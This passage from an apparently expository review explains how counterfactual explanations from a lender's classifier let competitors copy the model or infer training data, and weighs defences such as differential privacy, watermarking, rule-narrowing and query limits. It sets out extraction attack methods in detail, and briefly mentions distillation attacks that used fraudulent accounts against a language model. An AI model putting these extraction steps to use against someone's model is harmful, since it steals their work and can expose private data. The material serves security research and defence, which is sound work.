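- the smoothness of the training objective;
- the distance of the training records from the decision boundary;
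- how easily an observer can tell the model's outputs apart, for example outputs on training records from outputs on other records.

To predict an interaction, Duddu and colleagues look for factors that the defence and the risk share. They expect the defence to raise the risk if both change in the same direction as a factor increases, and to lower it if they change in opposite directions. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors in their tables. Training-set size, tail length, stable features and distance from the boundary suggest a lower risk, while capacity and distinguishable outputs suggest a higher one.

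When factors conflict, they let experts decide which one dominates. For most inference attacks they choose distinguishable outputs, because the attacks exploit them. With that choice they predict a higher risk, which matches the studies in their survey. But four of the six factors suggest a lower risk, so the match depends heavily on that choice. The choice is also less obvious when the attacker has counterfactuals and can measure distance from the boundary directly.

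The only factor they list for copying is model capacity, which they admit is not enough to support a prediction. They report that robust models are easier to steal, and suggest that a surrogate needs fewer queries because a robust model gives uniform answers to neighbouring inputs. But they also note that a robust model needs high capacity to learn a complex boundary, and that higher capacity makes a model harder to copy. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

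The survey also covers explanations, as a defence against unfairness. Duddu and colleagues link them to easier copying, easier membership inference and several other risks. A lender that uses adversarial training and provides counterfactuals therefore combines two measures that each seem to make copying and membership inference easier. The survey covers them separately, so it can't show whether the effects add up.

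Adversarial training can also weaken a defence against model copying. An owner can fingerprint a model by collecting adversarial examples that fool it and checking whether they also fool a suspected copy. This works less well when the model resists adversarial examples. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) describes a similar conflict, in which a later defence removes a weakness that an earlier one relied on.

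The framework describes correlations, as Duddu and colleagues acknowledge, and later work has shown how uncertain its predictions can be. *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) tested how adversarial training affects attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a hidden trait such as race or sex. The two shared factors had pointed to a lower risk, with the caveat that a third might override them. On census data, the attacker's accuracy rose as the training budget grew, from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex (guessing gives 50%). Waheed and colleagues treat changes of less than 5 points as insignificant. On photographs of faces, the results were inconsistent and the defended models were not very robust, so they drew no firm conclusion. The effect on copying also varied between datasets, and they called direct measurement essential.

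Defences for language models often seem to have side effects. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, examined 32 defended models for risks that the defences did not target. The risk changed significantly in 77.1% of 166 checks, and usually it rose. They did not study adversarial training of classifiers, so the percentage does not predict what would happen at the lender. It is more relevant that their direct questions to a model missed some increases, which appeared only under stronger attacks, such as attempts to extract training data. A lender that tested only its defended model's decisions could similarly miss what the counterfactuals reveal.

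### The reply from measurement

The argument shows that adversarial defences do not guarantee protection, but they may still provide some. Someone who expects them to help can therefore accept nearly all of it.

The lender's straight line is an extreme case, because one point reveals all of it. On a curved boundary, a counterfactual reveals only the part near it, and the size of that part depends on the boundary's shape, which the defence changes. Each counterfactual should reveal more if the defence makes the boundary smoother, which favours the critic, but less if the boundary has to bend more to fit the altered training inputs. The definitions don't determine which happens in a given model.

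There is also evidence that a defence can help with a problem it was not designed for. Waheed and colleagues planted records containing a trigger word in the training data of a language model that classifies text, so that the word would make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. Without a defence, 67 planted records out of 67,349 made the attack succeed 98.9% of the time. Training with strict differential privacy, which is meant to protect individual records, cut this to 2.0%. But with 3,367 planted records, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time despite the defence. Because testing only one of these amounts would have been misleading about the other, tests of adversarial defences against copying also need to vary the attacker's effort. A defence might stop a competitor with fifty counterfactuals but not one with five thousand.

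## The case for protecting the explanation itself

Counterfactuals show where a model's decision boundary runs, so a competitor can use a lender's counterfactuals to copy its model. On the third view of defence, the lender should therefore change the explanation, or control the service that releases it, whether or not the classifier resists adversarial examples. The lender needs a different defence to protect its training records than to protect its model.

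### Five routes to an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues sorted the attacks in their review by how the attacker gets hold of the explanation, and found five routes.

| Route | What the attacker does | What the model's owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Released by the service | Sends a query and receives an explanation with the answer | Put less into each explanation; limit queries per verified identity |
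| Derived by the attacker | Trains a surrogate on the decisions and computes explanations from it | Protect the decisions and scores as well |
| Leaked from someone else | Obtains an explanation written for another person | Encrypt stored explanations, restrict access, delete them early |
| Privileged access | Uses quantities available only during training or debugging | Restrict access to training data and model files |
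| Published by the owner | Studies a simplified model that the owner released to explain the real one | Test for leaks before publishing |

Attacks that use counterfactuals rely on the service to release them, so most of the defences below act when counterfactuals are released. Even if a lender stops giving counterfactuals, a competitor can build a rough surrogate from the lender's decisions and search it for counterfactuals. A leaked letter can also expose personal data without anyone querying the model. If the letter tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, it discloses her income to anyone who finds it, and adding noise while training the model would not prevent that.

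Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no single defence covers all five routes. Other risks fall outside these five. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) considers an applicant who wants a counterfactual without revealing her record to the lender. Its schemes hide her record completely and limit what she learns about the lender's data, but they do not protect the lender against competitors who copy its model.

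### Guarding the scores and leaving the explanation

Many classifiers return a score for each class along with the decision. The top score tends to be higher for records in the training data, so an attacker can train a second classifier to infer from the scores whether a record was in that data. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) defends against this by turning the scores into adversarial examples for the attacker's classifier. It searches for a small change to the scores that reduces that classifier to random guessing while the same class keeps the highest score. It then applies the change with a probability chosen to keep the average distortion within a set limit. The model's owner doesn't know which classifier the attacker uses, so the owner trains a substitute and relies on the fact that adversarial examples often work against several models.

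MemGuard worked against the attacks of its time, which used only the classifier's scores. Liu, Wu and colleagues (*Please Tell Me More*, 2024) attacked image classifiers that also return a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. They blurred the most important pixels first, or the least important first, and recorded how fast the classifier's confidence fell. It usually fell further for images in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues report that these attacks still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 with MemGuard in place, depending on the kind of explanation. The AUC is the chance that the attacker ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. In one setting without the defence, the attacks had reached an AUC of about 0.915 to 0.931.

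Oksuz and colleagues take this as evidence that protecting one output leaves another open to attack. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they also note that a version of the attack that blurred regions of the image without using any explanation did much better than older attacks. Some of MemGuard's failure may therefore come from the repeated queries. Another limitation is that Liu and colleagues tested heat maps rather than counterfactuals.

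*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a recent defence against copying, has a similar gap. It distorts a classifier's scores as much as possible without changing any decision. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained on the distorted scores was 29.6 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the true scores. But a surrogate trained only on the decisions was unaffected, and beat the one trained on distorted scores by 29.7 points. A competitor who receives decisions and counterfactuals could also ignore the scores.

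### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is the best-developed way of adding noise to what an owner releases. A randomised procedure $M$, such as a training algorithm, is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set of outputs $S$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. Here $\varepsilon$ measures the loss of privacy, not the size of an adversarial change, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose $\delta$ is zero and some outcome has a 2% chance without a particular applicant's record. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding the record can raise that chance to at most 2.2%. With $\varepsilon = 3$ it can raise it to about 40%, so a promise of differential privacy means little without the value of $\varepsilon$.

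A differential privacy guarantee still holds after further computation, so if a lender trains its model with differential privacy and computes counterfactuals from that model alone, the counterfactuals can't reveal more about any training record than the guarantee allows. In *Differentially Private Counterfactuals via Functional Mechanism*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022) used this property without changing the deployed model. They trained an autoencoder with noise added to its training objective, used it to build a noisy prototype of each class, and derived the counterfactuals from the prototypes.

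None of this guarantees that the model stays secret. Private training might shift the lender's straight boundary slightly, but one exact counterfactual would still reveal it. Only noise that makes the counterfactual less exact can protect against copying, and only experiments can show how much protection it gives.

### Noise in the generator

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) ran such an experiment in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*. They started from CounteRGAN, which trains a network called the generator to produce counterfactuals by proposing changes to a record. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the changed records from real ones. The generator learns to make changes that produce records the discriminator classifies as real and that move the explained classifier's prediction towards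 the desired class.

They made the generator private by changing how it learns. At each training step, the procedure

1. draws a random batch of $B$ examples and computes the gradient $g_i$ for each one;
2. shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$;
3. averages the gradients and adds random noise;
4. updates the generator's weights with the result.

In the usual form of this method, the noisy gradient is

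$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

With $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$, one example in a batch of 100 can contribute at most 0.01 to the average gradient, while the noise in each weight's gradient has a standard deviation of 0.03. Over many steps, the generator can still learn patterns that many examples share.

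Ezzeddine and colleagues give these settings but no value of $\varepsilon$, so the strength of the guarantee is unknown. Its scope is also doubtful because they added noise only when training the generator. The classifier and the discriminator were trained on the records without it, so a record could still influence the counterfactuals through either of them.

The attacker in the tests knew nothing about the training data. It sent between 50 and 1,000 random points and used the answers to train a surrogate to match the target's probabilities as well as its decisions. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers in financial difficulty, 50 to 200 queries gave a fidelity of 83–87% with ordinary counterfactuals and 60–75% with private ones. Over the full range of queries, fidelity was 60–83% with private counterfactuals and 57–79% with none. On a dataset of credit-card fraud, it was 63–82%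 with private counterfactuals and 60–81% with none. On California Housing, a dataset of house prices, it was 59–68% and 59–75%, so the attacker's best result was higher with no counterfactuals than with private ones.

These percentages may be misleading because only 492 of the 284,807 transactions in the fraud dataset were fraudulent. Unless the researchers balanced their test set, a surrogate that classified every transaction as legitimate would agree with an accurate model more than 99% of the time.

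Three other measures show how the noise affected the counterfactuals. Prediction gain is the increase in the model's probability for the desired class. The size of the change is the sum of the changes to the features. The third measure is the error an autoencoder makes when it rebuilds the record, which is lower for records that resemble the training data. Each cell gives the value for ordinary counterfactuals, then for private ones.

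| Dataset | Prediction gain | Size of change | Rebuilding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.243, 0.121 | 24.6, 17.0 | 8.6, 15.7 |
| Credit-card fraud | 0.700, 0.445 | 35.3, 10.5 | 3.1, 4.7 |
| California Housing | 0.633, 0.678 | 3.9, 1.0 | 1.4, 2.0 |

On the first two datasets, the private counterfactuals made smaller changes to the input, which is normally an advantage, but they also shifted the prediction less. On California Housing they shifted it slightly more with about a quarter of the input change, so noise doesn't always make a counterfactual less useful. All these figures come from counterfactuals for random points, so they don't measure what genuine applicants would lose.

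The rebuilding errors suggest why the defence worked. On Give Me Some Credit, the attacker's random points had a rebuilding error of 15.6. The ordinary generator turned them into much more realistic records, while the private one returned records as unrealistic as the queries. The ordinary generator therefore gave an attacker who knew nothing about borrowers realistic data as well as points near the boundary. The private generator might protect less against a rival lender, which already has realistic data from its own customers.

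### Noise in the model or in the explainer

A lender could also add noise to the classifier. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, 2025) compares adding noise to the classifier, the generator and both, using California Housing and a dataset of brain signals that show whether a person's eyes are open. The noise levels were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, all well below the 3 in the earlier experiment.

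On the housing data, fidelity without any noise rose from 70% at 50 queries to 80% at 1,000. With the most noise in the generator, it rose from 50% to 72%. The two classes are equal in size, so an attacker with 50 noisy counterfactuals did no better than chance. An attacker with 1,000 noisy counterfactuals still did slightly better than one with 50 clean ones. With noise in the classifier alone, fidelity reached at most 76% at noise level 0.1 and 75% at level 0.5. Adding noise to the generator as well lowered both figures to about 70%.

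The two kinds of noise affect different people. Noise in the classifier affects everyone it makes a decision about. On the brain-signal data, the highest noise level cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.85 and the share of positive cases the classifier found from 0.90 to 0.66. Noise in the generator doesn't change decisions, but it makes the advice worse for people who receive it. On the housing data, it cut the average prediction gain from 0.488 to 0.055. Suppose a lender accepts applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 0.5. A gain of 0.055 would take an applicant from 0.40 to 0.455. The lender would still refuse her, so the advice would not be a counterfactual, which by definition changes the decision.

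### Watermarks

A lender can instead give accurate counterfactuals and try to recognise any model that someone trains on them. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (Guo, Choudhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called CFMark. It adds a tiny change, the watermark $\theta_i$, to each counterfactual $x'_i$ before the lender releases it. A surrogate trained on the marked counterfactuals should be more confident about them than about the unmarked originals, which only the lender has.

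To find suitable marks, the lender rehearses the theft. It trains a stand-in for the thief's model, $c$, on marked counterfactuals, and a stand-in for an innocent model, $b$, without them. With $f$ as the lender's own model, it then looks for the marks that maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\lambda_1 \log \frac{c(x'_i + \theta_i)}{c(x'_i)} - \lambda_2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'_i + \theta_i) \,\|\, f(x'_i)\big) - \lambda_3 \log \frac{b(x'_i + \theta_i)}{b(x'_i)}\right],$$

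with no feature changing by more than a set limit. The first term rewards marks that raise the thief's confidence. The second penalises marks that change the lender's own prediction, where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The third penalises marks that would also raise an innocent model's confidence. The lender alternates between training both stand-ins for a few steps and improving the marks by projected gradient descent, the same method that adversarial training uses to find adversarial examples.

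To test a suspect model, the lender submits pairs of marked and unmarked counterfactuals and compares the model's scores with a paired t-test. The lender flags the model if the marked versions score higher by more than a chosen margin and the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05).

Guo and colleagues tested 1,800 surrogates across four datasets, three ways of generating counterfactuals and three extraction attacks. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of counterfactual-trained surrogates caught. It averaged about 0.89 and ranged from 0.52 to 1.00. Two of the three attacks used counterfactuals, so a test that flagged every surrogate would have been right two-thirds of the time and scored 0.80. The average is therefore less impressive than it looks. The lowest score, on credit-card customers with C-CHVAE, is well below 0.80.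 With DiCE, another counterfactual method, the same dataset gave 0.98.

The third term in the formula was essential. Without it, in the setting examined most closely, the test wrongly flagged 48 of 50 surrogates trained without counterfactuals. With enough weight on the term, the test flagged none of them and still detected every surrogate that had been trained on counterfactuals. The marks also survived attempts to remove them. Detection stayed almost perfect after further training. When an attacker deleted about 60% of the surrogate's connections, the test still detected more than three-quarters of the surrogates trained on counterfactuals, although the deletion had also made them worse copies.

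Watermarking makes counterfactuals only slightly less useful to applicants. On average, 1.3% fewer counterfactuals changed the decision, and the changes they required were 1.6% larger. But Ullah and Khojasteh write that watermarking "erects no barrier" to copying. By the time the lender can run the test, the competitor already has the model. The lender also has to find the model and obtain its scores, and a competitor that announces only decisions doesn't publish them. A p-value below 0.05 can support a claim of theft but doesn't prove it by itself. The innocent models in the experiment were trained on the lender's answers without counterfactuals, so the rate of false accusations against independently built models is still unknown.

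### True reasons that reveal little

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents Faithful Defense, a method that protects the model without adding noise. It applies to models made of rules, where the lender refuses anyone who satisfies at least one rule. If one rule is "income below $5,000", telling a refused applicant this rule would reveal the decision for everyone with an income that low. The lender can instead say that it refuses people with an income below $5,000 who are 20 or younger. This is true but covers fewer people. If 400 people in the lender's data have incomes below $5,000 and 30 of them are 20 or younger, a competitor learns the decision for 30 people instead of 400.

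The lender chooses extra conditions that the applicant meets, up to a maximum number, so that the explanation covers as few people in its data as possible. Finding the conditions that together exclude the most people is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. A simple procedure repeatedly adds the condition that excludes the most people still covered. It always excludes at least 63% as many people as the best possible choice, and it usually took less than a tenth of a second. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the lender reuses it and reveals nothing new.

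Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets, with an attacker who could send 2,000 queries. The attacker used each explanation to choose further queries, and the surrogate classified anyone who matched a collected explanation as rejected. On FICO and German Credit, the surrogate usually agreed with the target less under this method than when the lender revealed the bare rule or added conditions at random. In some cases, agreement was about as low as for surrogates built without explanations. The benefit was less clear on the third dataset.

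Faithful Defense was also compared with LIME, which approximates a model around one input and often misdescribes the model. On FICO, 19.8% of the applicants the model accepted matched a LIME explanation for refusal, while none matched one from Faithful Defense. However, when the attacker probed the edges of the explanations, LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better after the first 1,000 queries, because false explanations are less useful for copying the model.

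This kind of accuracy matters legally. Zhong and colleagues point out that US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, and argue that these must reflect how the model actually decided. They defend the extra conditions by noting that the lender could split its rule in two, one for people aged 20 or younger and one for everyone older, without changing any decision. The narrower explanation would then be one of the model's own rules.

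But an explanation of a refusal isn't recourse. An applicant who reads that the lender refuses people of 20 or younger with low incomes may decide to wait until she is 21, and the lender will refuse her again. Similarly, the lender with the boundary $3a + 4b = 5$ could truthfully tell the applicant at (0, 0) that it refuses everyone whose $a$ and $b$ are both at most 0.2. For all of those people, $3a + 4b$ is at most 1.4, so a competitor would learn almost nothing about the boundary, but the applicant wouldn't learn how to cross it.

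### Limits on queries

A lender can also leave its explanations unchanged and instead cap the number of queries per customer, or use a detector such as PRADA (2019), which looks for streams of queries that suggest someone is copying a model. Both make copying slower and harder. They work best when an attacker needs many queries, and counterfactuals reduce that number. In the 2024 experiment by Ezzeddine and colleagues, a surrogate of the model for Give Me Some Credit reached 80% fidelity with 50 queries when it had ordinary counterfactuals, but needed more than 1,000 without them.

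For some models, attackers can recover the whole decision rule. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to do this efficiently for decision trees and collections of trees, provided the service returns optimal counterfactuals. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few well-chosen queries are enough for linear models if the answers are exact. A query limit low enough to stop such attacks might also stop an applicant from checking her options a few times.

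Attackers can also divide the work among accounts. If the lender allows each customer five counterfactuals, ten accounts can collect fifty. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this tactic on an industrial scale, although against language models and without counterfactuals. It reports that three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account. A lender is better placed than an online service in one respect, because it checks identities before it lends, and a false applicant is harder to create than a false account. But the check has to come before the counterfactual, and lenders that offer instant online quotes may not want to check that early.

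Another weakness of detectors, which Ullah and Khojasteh note, is that they depend on the attacker's queries looking unusual, so they fail against queries that resemble ordinary data. For example, a rival lender could send lightly altered records of its own customers.

### Does protection defeat the purpose of an explanation?

One objection to adding noise is that it defeats the purpose of an explanation by making it less informative. Guo and colleagues raise this against the private counterfactuals of Yang and colleagues, and the fall in prediction gain from 0.488 to 0.055 supports it. Adding less noise doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a change can spoil an explanation without removing what the attacker uses. Oksuz and colleagues cite a test in which researchers altered heat maps with a technique borrowed from adversarial examples, and the accuracy of the copied models changed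 by at most 0.65 percentage points.

Those who favour protecting the explanation itself conclude that a defence should remove the information an attack depends on and keep what the recipient needs. How far this is possible depends on the attack. In membership inference the two are fairly separate, since a loan applicant needs to know what would get her the loan, not whether the model was trained on somebody's record. Defences may therefore be able to hide membership with only a modest loss of usefulness. One set of defences for image explanations cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% while reducing usefulness by at most 3.3% on average, and *Explanations Leak* (2026) applies differential privacy to the same problem for counterfactuals.

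Copying is harder to prevent in this way, because the applicant and the competitor want nearly the same thing. The applicant needs a nearby point that the lender would accept, and the competitor can use that point to estimate where the boundary is. Suppose the lender moves each counterfactual a random distance between 0 and 0.4 beyond the boundary. Every counterfactual still works, but the applicant at (0, 0) has to change by 1.2 on average instead of 1. A competitor who knows the range can subtract the average of 0.2. An estimate from one counterfactual is then typically off by about 0.12, and averaging over 100 of them reduces the error to about 0.01. The noise therefore makes applicants change more than they need to, while the competitor can remove most of it by collecting more counterfactuals. A curved boundary would make this harder, since fewer of the counterfactuals would fall near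 any one stretch of it.

The lender can withhold some information without harming applicants. Attackers copy a model more efficiently when they receive several different counterfactuals for each query, or two-sided counterfactuals, which go to accepted applicants as well as refused ones. Accepted applicants have little need to know what would have led to a refusal, so the lender can give counterfactuals only to refused applicants. This blocks the method in *DualCF*, which asks for the counterfactual of a counterfactual, because the lender would accept the first counterfactual and so would not return a second.

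## How a model is copied from its counterfactual explanations

A lender that gives counterfactuals only to refused applicants blocks one published way of copying its model, but a competitor can use others. The simplest attack uses counterfactuals as extra training data for the copy. Later attacks also rely on counterfactuals lying close to the decision boundary. If a counterfactual is the closest possible one to the applicant's original data, a competitor can work out part of the boundary from it geometrically, and for some models can recover the whole boundary.

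### Counterfactuals as training data

In the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues, the competitor sends a batch of records and receives a decision and a counterfactual for each. It then trains a surrogate on both the records and the counterfactuals, each labelled with the target's decision. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the competitor can send the queries all at once or spread them over many accounts.

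The targets were neural networks trained on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of Taiwanese credit-card customers (DCCC). With 1,000 queries on Adult, fidelity depended on what the attacker knew about the training data. An attacker with records from the same population reached 94–95%, and one who knew only the separate distribution of each feature reached about 93%. An attacker who knew neither and sent random points reached 84–86%. Knowing the target network's design gave no significant advantage over an attacker who didn't know it but could try five designs and keep the best.

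For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a surrogate on the decisions for 8,059 real records without any counterfactuals. Its fidelity was only 81%, but it was a weak baseline. About 76% of the people in the Adult data have the lower income, and this surrogate predicted income correctly 76% of the time, so it may have put nearly everyone in the larger class. Adding counterfactuals corrects the imbalance, because each record then has a counterfactual in the other class, but an attacker could also correct it by discarding some of the low earners. Balance probably doesn't fully explain why counterfactuals help, though. *DualCF* used a class-balanced version of Give Me Some Credit, and surrogates trained with counterfactuals still did better there than those trained on decisions alone.

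### Why the copied boundary shifts

Treating counterfactuals as ordinary records makes the attacker's copy less accurate. Suppose a competitor has one refused applicant, at (0, 0), and the counterfactual (0.6, 0.8). A surrogate trained on these two points, labelled "refuse" and "accept", tends to put its boundary about halfway between them, where it separates them most clearly. The copied boundary is then the line $3a + 4b = 2.5$, which passes through (0.3, 0.4), whereas the lender's boundary is $3a + 4b = 5$. If applicants are spread evenly over the square of possible values, the copy wrongly accepts 57% of them.

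More queries reduce the error, because some refused applicants will be close to the lender's boundary and will push the copied boundary towards it. But if the counterfactuals are one-sided, the remaining error tends to make the copy too lenient, because every point the lender supplies near its boundary is labelled "accept", while the refused points are mostly farther away. This matters to a competitor that plans to lend money using the copy.

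Two-sided counterfactuals help keep the copied boundary close to the lender's line. An accepted applicant at (1, 1) would receive the counterfactual (0.76, 0.68), which is on the line and has the label "refuse". The surrogate then has points of both classes next to the line, and its boundary has to run between them. The copied boundary can still bend in different places depending on which records the attacker sent, and *DualCF* found this effect strongest when there were few queries.

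### The counterfactual of a counterfactual

The attack in *DualCF* avoids this problem by replacing the distant records. The attacker submits a record, receives its counterfactual, and submits that counterfactual as a new query. The second counterfactual lies just across the boundary, on the original record's side. The attacker trains the surrogate on the two counterfactuals and drops the original record, though a variant called DualCFX keeps it.

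Suppose the lender moves every counterfactual 0.1 beyond the point where its decision changes. The applicant at (0, 0) receives (0.66, 0.88), and when the competitor submits that point, the lender returns (0.54, 0.72). The midpoint of these two counterfactuals, (0.6, 0.8), is on the decision line, and the direction from one to the other is the direction of the lender's weights. *DualCF* proves that one such pair is enough to copy any linear model. The competitor doesn't need to know the margin, because the two margins cancel. A fixed margin therefore doesn't protect a linear model if the lender gives counterfactuals for both decisions.

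There is no such proof for neural networks. *DualCF* tested the attack on five datasets, two of them synthetic, and averaged 100 runs for each number of queries. With few queries, the two variants gave the highest fidelity on all five datasets, and their results generally varied less from run to run. The other attacks caught up as the number of queries grew. Each starting record requires two requests from the attacker, so comparing attacks by number of starting records makes the method look better than it is.

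The experiments also tested whether a lender could defend its model by returning only counterfactuals that the model accepts with high confidence. Raising the required probability from 0.6 to 0.9 made little difference to the copy's fidelity. Ordinary training pushes a network to be confident about every training record, so its probabilities rise steeply across the decision boundary. A point with a probability of 0.9 can still be very close to that boundary.

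### What the closest counterfactual reveals

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, asked how much an attacker can learn if each counterfactual is the closest one to the original record in straight-line distance. They proved that the shortest path from a record to the decision boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, even when the boundary is curved, provided the boundary is smooth at that point.

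To see why, draw a ball around the record $x$ that just reaches its counterfactual $w$. No part of the boundary can lie inside the ball, because it would be closer than $w$. The boundary therefore touches the ball at $w$ without entering it, so the two share a tangent plane there. The line from the centre of a ball to its surface is at right angles to that plane. An attacker who has $x$ and $w$ can write the plane down as the set of points $z$ with

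$$(w - x) \cdot (z - w) = 0.$$

For the lender, with $x$ at (0, 0) and $w$ at (0.6, 0.8), this is again the line $3a + 4b = 5$. The counterfactual fixes the boundary's position, and the direction from $x$ to the counterfactual fixes its orientation. The competitor knows that (0, 0) is on the refused side, so it has the whole model without training anything.

Dissanayake and Dutta conclude that a linear model falls to a single query if counterfactuals are two-sided. If they are one-sided, a query succeeds only when the lender refuses it, so the chance of success after $n$ random queries is

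$$1 - (1 - v)^n,$$

where $v$ is the share of the input space that the model refuses. The lender refuses 5/6 of its square, which gives 83% after one query and 97% after two. And a competitor that already knows one kind of applicant the lender refuses has no reason to query at random. Restricting counterfactuals to refused applicants therefore does almost nothing for a lender with a straight boundary, even though it stops DualCF.

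These figures are slightly too high for the lender, because its features can't exceed 1. The shortest path from an applicant at (1, 0) to the line would end at (1.24, 0.32), which isn't allowed, so the lender returns (1, 0.5) instead. That path isn't at right angles to the line, so the construction would give the false boundary $b = 0.5$. The corners where this happens take up about 17% of the square, so one random query succeeds about 67% of the time with one-sided counterfactuals and 83% with two-sided ones. But the competitor can see that the answer lies at a feature's limit, and can try again from a different point.

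### Curved boundaries

On a curved boundary, each counterfactual gives the tangent plane at one point. If the accepted region is convex, meaning that it has no dents, it lies entirely on one side of every such plane. The competitor can treat each plane as a cut that removes refused applicants, and what remains after $n$ cuts is a region with flat sides that encloses the true one. For a boundary that also curves smoothly, Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the expected share of inputs the copy gets wrong shrinks in proportion to

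$$n^{-2/(d-1)}$$

when $n$ is large, where $d$ is the number of features and the inputs are spread evenly.

The error falls more slowly when the model has more features. With two features, doubling the queries cuts the error to a quarter. With 11, the exponent is −0.2 and halving the error takes 32 times as many queries, and with 21 it takes 1,024 times as many. Lenders can't rely on this slow rate for protection, because in attacks on Adult and the FICO credit data the error fell faster. Those attackers trained neural networks as surrogates instead of assembling planes, so they could pick up regularities in the boundary that the planes miss.

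An attacker who queries only refused applicants can cover the boundary of a convex accepted region well with a modest number of queries, because the closest counterfactuals are packed more tightly than the applicants themselves. The region is harder to copy if it curves inward around the applicants, because their counterfactuals then spread out and leave gaps along the boundary.

Few neural networks have convex accepted regions, but for a common type (ReLU networks) the boundary consists of flat pieces. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each cell it crosses. One exact counterfactual in each of those cells then reveals everything. The chance of getting them all with $n$ random queries is at least

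$$1 - k\,(1 - v^*)^n,$$

where $k$ is the number of cells that the boundary crosses. For each of these cells, some share of the input space has its closest counterfactual there, and $v^*$ is the smallest such share. If the boundary crosses 7 cells and $v^*$ is 5%, then 50 queries guarantee success with a probability of only 46%, but 100 queries guarantee it with a probability of 96%. A more convoluted boundary crosses more cells and tends to have a smaller $v^*$, so the attacker needs more queries. The formula can't tell a lender how many counterfactuals it may safely release, because nobody has a way to calculate $k$ and $v^*$ for a real model.

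### Copying without exact counterfactuals

Services often return counterfactuals that are close to the original record but not the closest possible. The tangent construction then fails, so Dissanayake and Dutta designed the Counterfactual Clamping Attack, which needs only approximate, one-sided counterfactuals. It differs from the method of Aïvodji and colleagues in how the surrogate learns from a counterfactual.

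In the earlier attack, labelling a counterfactual "accept" trains the surrogate to raise its probability for that counterfactual towards 1, which moves the copied boundary away from the counterfactual and towards the refused records. In the clamping attack, training penalises the surrogate only when its probability for a counterfactual is below 0.5, so the counterfactual stops moving the boundary once the surrogate accepts it, even narrowly. The refused records still push the boundary away from themselves, so it should settle near the counterfactuals, where the real boundary is.

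The penalty is one-sided because some counterfactuals lie well inside the accepted region. Dissanayake and Dutta also tried training the surrogate to give every counterfactual a probability of exactly 0.5, but this worked less well. They suggest that the deeper counterfactuals then pull the copied boundary too far into the accepted region.

The two attacks were compared on four datasets, with 400 queries and one-sided counterfactuals for each attack. Fidelity was measured on test records and on random points, and averaged over 100 runs. The results below, in per cent, are for surrogates with the same design as the target.

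| Dataset | Test records, ordinary labels | Test records, clamping | Random points, ordinary labels | Random points, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91 | 94 | 84 | 91 |
| COMPAS | 92 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| DCCC | 89 | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| FICO | 91 | 96 | 92 | 94 |

The largest gain was on the DCCC test records, where disagreements with the target fell from 11 in 100 to 1 in 100. The ordinary attack's results there also varied far more between runs than the clamping attack's. When the surrogate had an extra layer that the target lacked, clamping still raised fidelity on the DCCC test records from 90% to 97%, but it made no difference on random points for COMPAS or DCCC. Dissanayake and Dutta had equalised the classes in Adult and DCCC, and the other two datasets were nearly balanced, so a copy that gave everyone the same decision would probably have had low fidelity.

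The clamping attack also gives some idea of how much one-sided counterfactuals protect a neural network. With 200 queries on the FICO data, a copy trained on one-sided counterfactuals agreed with the original model on 92% of test records. When the attack also had two-sided counterfactuals and the counterfactuals of those counterfactuals, agreement reached 98%, the same as for DualCFX. On DCCC the figures were 98% and 99%. Restricting the attack to one-sided counterfactuals quadrupled disagreements on FICO, partly because the two-sided attack had more training data. A competitor might recover much of the lost agreement with more queries, since the one-sided attack reached 96% on FICO with 400.

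Changing the kind of counterfactual had a limited effect on how well clamping worked. With 200 queries on FICO, clamping reached 96% on test records both when the service returned counterfactuals that changed few features and when it returned the nearest accepted person in the data. It reached 82% when the service used C-CHVAE, which searches among realistic records.

### Exact copies of linear models

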